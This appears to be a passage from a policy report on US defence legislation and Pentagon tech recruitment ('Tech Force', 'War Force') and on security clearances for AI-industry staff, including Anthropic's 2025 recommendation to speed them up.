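The House drafts of that bill for the 2027 fiscal year, as of June, would not set up a reserve of people with clearances. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, one section would bring the Tech Force into the Pentagon as a pilot scheme, and another would test faster recruitment in important technologies, including AI. Congress may have changed the text since. The Pentagon launched its own recruitment drive, "War Force", through the Tech Force at the end of June without waiting for the bill, as Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*. War Force has no reserve either.

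In March 2025, in its recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic urged the government to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry so that they could work more closely with the intelligence agencies. The President's June memorandum offers companies help with vetting staff. This could help a company find a spy among its engineers, but it wouldn't give the other engineers access to classified information.
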